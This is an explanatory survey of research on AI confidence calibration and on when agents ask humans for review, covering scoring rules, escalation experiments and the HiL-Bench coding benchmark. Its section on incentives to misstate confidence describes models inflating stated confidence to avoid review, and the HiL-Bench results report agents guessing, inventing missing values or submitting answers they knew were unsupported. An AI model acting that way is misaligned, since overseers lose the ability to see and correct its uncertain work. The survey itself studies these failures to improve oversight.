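A designer can also combine several signals. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, trains a second model on such signals to estimate the probability that the first model is right. If the estimate is below a threshold based on the costs of errors and reviews, the case goes to a person.

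In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) trace this research to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Predicting whether an agent will finish a long task is harder.

### Scoring confidence

Researchers usually score confidence with two measures, and lower is better for both. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong.

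Suppose a model sorts five receipts into expense categories:

| Receipt | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 4 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 5 | 60% | No | 0.36 |

In the 90% group, two of three answers are right, so the gap is 23.3 points. In the 60% group, half are right, so the gap is 10 points. The ECE is 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.10 = 0.18. The squared differences add up to 1.35, so the Brier score is 0.27. This is worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% every time, mainly because of the one wrong answer it gave at 90% confidence.

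The two measures can rank the same sets of confidence levels differently. If the model stated 80% on the three receipts it got right and 40% on the other two, its ECE would rise to 0.28, but its Brier score would fall to 0.088 because its confidence would be higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. If it stated 60% on all five, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would fall only to 0.24.

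### Confidence on single questions

Language models are usually overconfident, but how much depends on the difficulty of the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 11 models, found the most overconfidence on difficult tests and underconfidence on the easiest ones. A model that stated about 80% confidence on every question would produce this pattern. Some small models barely vary their confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that had been trained to follow instructions reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

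Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135. Training models to follow instructions seems to make their stated confidence less accurate, since the expected calibration error was 0.287 for models with this training and 0.191 for models without it. Adding criticism or approval to the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities.

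Probes can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model trained to forecast news events. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. A probe reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.093 to 0.044 for this model, and from 0.287 to 0.054 for another model, GLM-4.7-Flash.

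These comparisons somewhat favor the probe, because it was trained on thousands of marked answers and the stated confidence was not adjusted in this way. For the forecasting model, the probe and the stated confidence had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76, so the probe would improve a fixed request threshold but not the ranking of forecasts for review. For a third model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was also better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.69 for the stated confidence.

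Sarfati and colleagues also had a larger version of the forecasting model answer without reasoning first. It stated almost the same confidence on each question as it did after reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). For this model, a designer could decide whether to involve a person before having the model reason.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) offers one explanation for why information inside the model fails to reach its stated confidence. It argues that, at least in the models and task it studied, stated confidence works as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible, while a probe can detect that the model is working from corrupted input. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that stated confidence and token probabilities each capture part of a richer internal representation of confidence. But that representation was itself only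 weakly related to being right, with an AUROC of 0.59, so reporting it perfectly would still leave many errors undetected.

### Confidence during long tasks

An agent that works for many steps needs to judge whether the whole task will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 software tasks that required changes to about four files on average. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt.

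| Model | Tasks completed | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After seeing the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell as the work went on, but they fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the decline isn't good evidence of growing awareness of trouble. Confidence was high again once the copy saw a finished solution. For all three models, the estimates made before work began ranked the tasks slightly better than those made at the end, although the differences were too small to be statistically reliable with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from the task's difficulty.

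When the researchers told the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance. A team that sent code to a person only when the estimate was below 70% would have missed 72% of the failures with the ordinary reviews and 45% with the bug-hunting reviews.

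For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the bug-hunting instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code by nearly the same amount. A statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, much lower than the bug-hunting instruction did. This correction fixes the average level of confidence but doesn't help an overseer find the bad code.

All three models date from late 2025. If a newer model completes more tasks and states the same confidence, the gap will shrink even if the model is no better at recognizing its failures. Discrimination is therefore the more important result to retest on newer models.

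Li and colleagues found much better discrimination at the end of a different kind of task, answering difficult questions by searching the web. Their agents, built on five models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals the researchers tried, including those based on token probabilities, had an AUROC above 0.60. Combining the signals didn't help.

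Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. On one set of questions, this happened in 87% of attempts, 8.5 times per attempt on average. An agent's confidence in a search it is about to drop is only weakly related to whether it will eventually find the answer. Within five steps of the last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and success rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5.

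Final confidence may have worked so much better here than in the software tests because these answers are easier to check. An agent looking for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador can compare a candidate with each clue, while a reviewer who can't run the code has no comparable check.

Li and colleagues recommend letting a research agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than intervening partway. Waiting until the end to request human review would also suit an agent that only produces a report. It doesn't suit an agent that sends payments or deletes files as it works, because the damage may be done before its final confidence is available.

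*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that agents are also overconfident because they tend to justify actions they have already chosen. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that web search makes agents more overconfident because it returns unreliable material. But Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes forecasting agents that were too cautious, including one based on Claude Opus 4.6.

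### Eight models that could act or escalate

A model may fail to ask for review because it overestimates its accuracy or because the confidence level below which it asks is too low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed an experiment to separate these causes. They tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest canceled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labeled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. An answer counted as right if it matched the record, so a model that disagreed with a lender's bad decision would be marked wrong.

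Each trial has two turns. In the first, the model reads a case and a hint, gives its reasoning in one sentence and makes a prediction. In the second, it sees its prediction and chooses whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The hint gives the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that type. For example, if the hint is that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, a prediction of approval for such an applicant has a 91% chance of being right.

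Every model escalated less often when the hint indicated higher accuracy, but overall escalation rates differed greatly among models. To summarize each model's rates, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to them and found the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

| Family | Model with the lower threshold | Model with the higher threshold |
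|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini: 53% | GPT-5-nano: 91% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B: 56% | Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick: 92% | Llama 3.3 70B: over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. The prompts at this stage didn't specify how bad an error was compared with a request, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. By the rule for a single request, 53% is right if an error is about twice as bad as a request, and 91% is right if it is about 11 times as bad. A company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano to save money could see a large rise in requests. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

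The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate, rather than asking for a number. Suppose a model escalates 40% of cases when told its accuracy is 75%, and 20% when told it is 90%. If it escalates 20% of loan applications without a hint, its inferred estimate of its accuracy on loan applications is 90%. If it is right on only 70% of them, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

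This inference assumes that a model treats its own sense of accuracy just as it treats an accuracy figure in the prompt. That may not hold, because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as the hinted accuracy rose, so something else was affecting their decisions. The inferred figures are best treated as approximate.

The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case (66%). Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual average accuracy ranged only from 75% to 80%. A model's stated confidence didn't predict how often it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate but still escalated most of the time.

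GPT-5-mini underestimates its accuracy on loans and overestimates it on comments. These errors cancel out in its average, but they can lead it to escalate the wrong cases. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on one type of loan and 60% of the time on one type of comment. With its largest errors (38 points too low on loans and 27 too high on comments), it would estimate its accuracy at 52% and 87%. If an error is four times as bad as a request for review, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%, so it should decide the loans itself and escalate the comments. Based on its self-estimates, it would escalate the loans and decide the comments itself.

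### Prompting and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to correct two models' decisions. They restored the hint, told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and let them reason more. They counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected loss, given the hinted accuracy.

| Change to the prompt or settings | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
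| None | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Costs stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Both | 87.1% | 78.8% |

More reasoning alone made Qwen3.5-9B's predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so its decisions didn't improve. They improved only when the model was given the costs and could reason about them.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, did better still. The examples taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model made the right choice in 100% of cases in the main test, including on film ratings, which the training had left out. Without the hint, the figure fell to about 84%.

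Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model knew its own accuracy. Without a hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic with it. The test used cost ratios from 2 to 50. A model that assumed 80% accuracy on every case would always act at ratios of 2 and 4 and always escalate at 8 and above. Those decisions would often be right, because at extreme ratios the best choice is the same for almost every case. At a ratio of 4, where the best choice varies from case to case, the fine-tuned model was right only 48–68% of the time.

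The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to apply the cost rule reliably to a probability it is given, which is useful when audited records or a second model can provide one. The experiment doesn't show that the model learned to recognize its own uncertainty.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to rely on their own confidence estimates when deciding whether to answer. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the test condition. When the penalty is 100 points, answering makes sense only for a model that is at least 99% sure. The models kept answering nearly everything, even on an exam so hard that they got many questions wrong. Telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

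Wang and colleagues also calculated how the models would have scored if a simple program had decided whether to answer by comparing each model's stated confidence with the correct threshold. On the hard exam, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models would have lost fewer points but still scored below the zero they would have received for never answering. The models failed to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, and that confidence was also too high.

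Both experiments tested GPT-5-mini, which responded to costs much more in the one by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. That experiment gave the model the accuracy and asked about escalation separately, after the prediction. Either feature might explain the difference. Designers can easily copy the separate escalation question.

### Training models to report honest probabilities

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for expressing doubt. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests scored this way reward unwarranted guessing.

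A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities instead. The Brier score is one. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right and *q* the probability it states. Its average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the average penalty is lowest when *q* = *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring, the same model would do best by stating 100%, with an average penalty of 0.40 compared with 0.48 for stating 60%.

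*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a close link between this rule and request thresholds. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence *q* is at least some threshold *t*. It scores 1 − *t* if it is right, −*t* if it is wrong, and 0 if it abstains, so answering raises its expected score only if its real chance of being right is above *t*. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, a right answer scores *q* − *q*²/2 and a wrong one scores −*q*²/2. Doubled, these scores equal one point for a right answer, or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. Training a model on this reward in effect trains it for every possible weighting of errors against reviews.

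Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on this combined reward. Without the point for a right answer, a model could avoid the Brier penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With the combined reward, an honest model whose answer has probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so it earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

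On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, a model trained only for correctness had an accuracy of 63.0% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, while a model trained with the combined reward had 62.1% and 0.03. The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question, where the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only for correctness and 0.40 for the original model. A designer who used the 0.03 to set a threshold for requesting human review would greatly overestimate how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

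Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that such a reward can encourage wrong answers. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest model with probability *p* of being correct receives an average reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. It can then score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. A small model trained this way did so, sometimes answering "Unknown". Its accuracy fell from 21% to under 10% on the hardest questions in one dataset, and to almost zero on a set of mathematics problems.

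Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that favor honest reporting but penalize small errors in one direction more than the other. In most of their tests, models trained with these rewards tended to err in the direction the theory predicted. This could help a designer who can't get perfect calibration and would rather have excessive requests than missed ones.

Even after calibration training, a model's stated confidence may not reflect all the relevant information in its activations. Sarfati and colleagues trained a model with another calibration method and tested it on competition mathematics. A probe of its activations still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other signal they compared, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.87 for the next best. Most calibration training has also scored only single answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that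 the earlier methods it reviews don't train an agent to predict whether it will succeed at a long task, where the measured overconfidence is greatest.

### Incentives to misstate confidence

A proper scoring rule favors honesty only if the stated confidence doesn't affect the model's reward in some other way. In a system that asks for review, it often does, because low confidence triggers a request.

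Suppose training gives a system one point for a right action and nothing for a wrong one. If the system asks for review, the reviewer completes the task, but a 0.5 penalty for asking leaves the system with half a point. It must ask whenever its stated confidence is below 75%. On a case where it has a 60% chance of being right, it will ask and earn 0.5 if it reports its confidence honestly. If it states 76%, it acts alone and earns 0.6 on average. Training will therefore push its stated confidence above the threshold, and the overseer will never see the case.

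Adding a Brier penalty may not be enough to prevent this. Stating 76% instead of 60% increases the average penalty by 0.16², or about 0.026, which is less than the 0.1 the system gains. The penalty would need nearly four times the weight to remove the incentive. A reward that counts only tasks finished without help makes the incentive stronger, since asking then earns nothing and acting always earns something.

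Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a related problem in which an agent earns a fee whenever a user relies on it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it herself, and she sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates. If she takes reports to be honest, she will attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck. The agent can then exaggerate without hurting its reputation, so honest reporting can't last. They prove this for a two-round game.

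They also put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, but almost never reported low confidence on tasks it would probably complete. In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances on real mathematics questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. Its average confidence was also 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it.

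The researchers described the payments in the prompt and simulated the user, so the result shows how one model responds to a known incentive. It doesn't show that training has already taught deployed systems to exaggerate.

Discounting the reports of a system known to exaggerate its confidence may not be enough to correct for the exaggeration. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the exaggeration they measured, a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could have gained from delegating, and 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerates. If a system states 90% both when its chance of being right is 90% and when it is 60%, an overseer who lowers every report to 75% still can't tell which cases to review.

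## Tests in which coding agents must notice missing information

A coding agent may be halfway through a task before it reaches something the instructions left out, and it has to notice the gap before it can decide whether to ask. A model that predicts a loan decision, however, is given the whole case at the start and only needs to judge how likely it is to be right. Several benchmarks test whether coding agents notice gaps by removing information from a task and recording whether the agent asks for it. They score the agent's questions and its finished work, so it never has to state its confidence.

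### How HiL-Bench works

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, describe a test of this kind that they built at the company Scale AI. In half of its 300 tasks, the agent has to fix a problem in a large codebase. In the other half, it has to write a database query that answers a question. Annotators started from tasks that leading models could already solve and put three to five blockers into each. A blocker is a gap that only a person can fill. The full paper, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, sorts the 1,131 blockers into three types:

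- Missing information (42%). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing in the database defines "quick".
- Ambiguous requests (36%). A question asks about countries in the Middle East, and different users would list different countries.
- Contradictory information (22%). A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

Each blocker must have one exact answer that the agent can't guess or find in the files. For example, annotators couldn't leave out a port number if the answer was 8080, because an experienced developer would try that first. Two automated checks enforce this. A task passes only if models that can't ask questions solve it no more than 5% of the time, and at least one model solves it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers in advance.

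Most blockers become visible only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the blockers in the database tasks when it had the task description and could ask questions but had no access to the database. It resolved 61% when it had access.

Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, simulates a person who answers the agent's questions. It compares each question with the task's blockers and a set of sample phrasings. If the question matches a blocker, the agent receives the stored answer; otherwise, it receives "irrelevant question".

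### Ask-F1

The benchmark's main score for questions combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant to a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolved. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. In Elfeki and colleagues' example, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of a task's five blockers. Its recall is 80%, but only four of its questions are relevant, so its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

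If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2*R* / (2*R* + irrelevant questions + unresolved blockers),

where *R* is the number of relevant questions. In the example, this is 8 / (8 + 46 + 1). An irrelevant question and an unresolved blocker therefore count equally, although the first may cost someone a few seconds and the second is enough to fail the task. An agent that resolves all five blockers with 50 questions can complete the task, and it scores 18%. An agent that asks one good question and then guesses the rest will almost certainly fail, but it scores 33%.

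The formula also implies that one more question raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the agent's current Ask-F1. An agent scoring 40% gains from any question with more than a 20% chance, while one scoring 80% needs more than a 40% chance. Under the cost rule for a single request, the threshold for asking would depend on the costs of errors and reviews, not on how good the agent's other questions were.

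### Results in spring 2026

Elfeki and colleagues tested four models in SWE-agent, a program that gives a language model tools for reading, editing and running code. They told each model in its instructions that it could ask a knowledgeable person. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Blockers resolved | Questions that were relevant | Ask-F1 |
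|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
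| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. In the text, results on software tasks with full information range from 64% to 88%, and the best results when agents had to ask are 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks.

On either set of figures, the models solved far fewer tasks when they had to ask. But the share of tasks solved exaggerates how badly they asked, because a single unresolved blocker fails the task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks. Claude solved 39% of the database tasks, so missed blockers are enough to explain its drop from 91%. The same calculation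 for GPT-5.4 gives about 1%, but the model solved 17%. It may have resolved most of the blockers on some tasks and none on others.

All the models except GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 resolved a much smaller share of blockers on software tasks than on database tasks, and no model reached 40% on software. The paper attributes this difference to general engineering practice, which offers a plausible default for most gaps in a software task, so the agent fills them in and continues. A missing business definition in a database is easier to notice.

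### How the models failed

Elfeki and colleagues had another language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions without noticing that information was missing. In a task about mentorship badges, for instance, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini asked more often on database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad to match a blocker.

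Claude sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This happened in 45% of the database-task failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that recognizing uncertainty and resolving it are separate skills.

That may be true, but the 45% is weak evidence for it. It comes from 9 attempts out of 20, in runs where Claude had nobody to ask. When the models could ask, Claude's figure was 40%, again out of 20 attempts, and the other models' figures were between 29% and 35%. That difference could easily be chance.

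### Newer models

These scores are now far out of date. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the HiL-Bench leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3%. The leaderboard appears to report the share of all tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The best result on that measure in the spring was 24%.

Better models explain only part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.6 itself rose from 24% in the spring to 38.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from about 20% to 35.3%. The test or the way Scale AI runs it has probably changed. Training on the test's tasks may also have raised scores, since 200 of the 300 are public and the leaderboard seems to include them. Its margins of error are about the size one would expect if it used all 300.

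An agent can score near 80% and still often fail to ask for missing information. If it resolves each of four blockers 80% of the time, it resolves all four in 41% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 79% of tasks. A model near the top of the leaderboard could therefore fail more than half of its individual attempts, and users usually see only one attempt.

The share of tasks solved doesn't show how many irrelevant questions the agent asked, either. In the spring, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 each solved about 20% of tasks, but Gemini's Ask-F1 was 43% and GLM's was 30%.

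### The software around the model

Programmers usually run these models in products such as Claude Code or Codex. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools and instructions and runs it step by step. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM-5.1.

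With default settings, the agents rarely asked. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity have built-in tools for asking the user questions, but the harness sometimes strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code. Since most HiL-Bench blockers appear only during the work, the harness, rather than the model's judgment, may have caused some of the missed requests.

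The researchers then added a second tool for asking questions, with detailed instructions on when and how to use it. The agents used this tool more readily than the question tools that came with the harness. In one version, the researchers told the agent that it must ask and would fail the task if it didn't. Codex solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%, and asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. Claude Code solved 12% or 15% (the write-up gives both figures), up from 3%, and asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt.

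A different change helped Claude Code more. The basic added instructions let an agent skip a question if it believed the codebase held the answer. When the researchers replaced this permission with a rule that even implicit answers in the codebase were not good enough, Claude Code's success rate rose by 22%, apparently in relative terms. The rule made no difference to Codex, which was already asking about as often as it could.

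Codex and Claude Code ran different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the model. As a rough guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 score almost the same in SWE-agent on the leaderboard, at 41.7% and 39.7%. With the stronger instructions in Claude Code and Codex, one solved at most 15% of tasks and the other 53%. The two tests may differ in other ways, but gaps this large suggest that when an agent asks for information depends on the model, the harness and the instructions together. GPT-5.5 also tended to ask early in SWE-agent but explore first in Codex.

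The rule against inferring answers would lead an agent to make many excessive requests in ordinary work, where the codebase often contains the answer. HiL-Bench can't measure this drawback. The files in its tasks never contain the answer to a blocker, so an agent loses nothing by refusing to infer one.

### Training agents to ask better questions

Elfeki and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found. For example, an agent that found three of four blockers with three relevant questions, but also asked three irrelevant ones, would receive 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.35 points. They didn't use Ask-F1 as the reward because a single score at the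 end gives the model little information about which questions helped.

The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each version on 30 new tasks of both kinds.

| Tested on | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after training on the other kind of task | Ask-F1 after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% |
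| Software tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% |

The share of tasks solved rose from 11% to 24% on databases and from 1% to 7% on software after training on the same kind of task. With 30 test tasks, these gains amount to about four more database tasks and about two more software tasks.

Elfeki and colleagues take the transfer between domains as evidence that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to ask more often and more specifically whatever the task, since both kinds of task use the same tool and the same simulated person. The reward encourages frequent questions. With four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points and an irrelevant question loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. Training also included no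 tasks on which the model should have asked nothing. Testing it on tasks with no missing information would help to separate the two explanations.

ProactiveBench, a benchmark for models that interpret images, included a check on whether models that ask for help recognize that they need it. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes tasks that a model can't solve without help from the user, such as identifying an object behind a block. Some of the 22 models seemed to ask for help fairly often. But when the researchers replaced the useful requests with useless ones, such as rewinding the video in a task about a sketch, those models chose the useless requests just as readily, and one raised its rate from 37% to 49%. They had been guessing among the options rather than recognizing that they needed help.

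ProactiveBench also trained two small models with a higher reward for a right answer than for a request, so that a model would benefit from asking only when it was stuck. These models scored 37.4% and 38.6%, higher than all 22 other models.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards questions according to how much the user's replies help. A fixed reference model estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the reply, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4, and if it doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. A separate bonus or penalty depends on whether the query was ambiguous and whether the model asked. The training data therefore need to include both clear and ambiguous queries, but the model gets no bonus for not asking about a clear one.

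Training can also reduce the number of questions without making the results worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined which missing details most affect success on software tasks and which questions users can answer, and built a reward from both. A question-writing model with 8 billion parameters, trained on this reward, did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It reached 88% of the performance possible with full information.

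### Tasks with nothing missing

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask during long tasks, notes that HiL-Bench penalizes both over-asking and missed escalation. But every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so it penalizes over-asking only on tasks where the agent does need to ask about something. An agent that assumes every task requires a person's help would always be correct.

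Complete tasks may be common in practice, and a test that leaves them out can't detect needless questions about them. Suppose 10 of every 100 tasks at a company have a blocker. An agent resolves all 10 with one question each, but also asks one needless question on half of the other 90 tasks. It interrupts people 45 times needlessly and 10 times for a good reason, yet it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of tasks like the 10.

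*CONTRA* (2026) compares ways of generating questions on ClarifyCodeBench, which has 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones. It counts questions on complete tasks as irrelevant when it computes precision. For its comparison of harnesses, it also reports the share of complete tasks on which an agent asks any question, which is more revealing than precision. Suppose an agent asks 500 questions on the incomplete tasks, 400 of them relevant, and one question on each of the 80 complete tasks. Those 80 questions lower its precision only from 80% to 69%, even though it interrupted the user on every complete task.

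*CLEAT* (2026), which proposes another training method, makes a similar distinction. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of all instructions, vague or complete. Other methods with similar request rates on vague instructions differed substantially in how often they chose correctly across all instructions.

*LHAW* separates missing details that are worth a question from those that aren't. It classifies 285 tasks, each with information removed, by what happens when agents attempt them. A gap is outcome-critical if agents fail without the information, benign if they succeed anyway, and divergent if the results vary. The *LHAW* judge flags a question as unnecessary if the task description already answers it, and can also flag an agent that asks three or more questions for too little improvement. This comes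 closer than Ask-F1 to weighing the consequences of asking or not asking, but the cutoff for "too little" is the same for every task, however serious a failure would be.

*AgentAbstain* summarizes several earlier tests that, like HiL-Bench, found many missed requests. In ClarifyMT-Bench, ten language models tended to ask too little, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents tended to make up missing values instead of asking for them.

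### Simulated people who answer

The simulated person in HiL-Bench makes scores easy to reproduce, but it judges questions differently from a real colleague. When human annotators checked its decisions, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. If its mistakes were independent, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers only 69% of the time. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but not if it treated the reply "irrelevant question" as correct.

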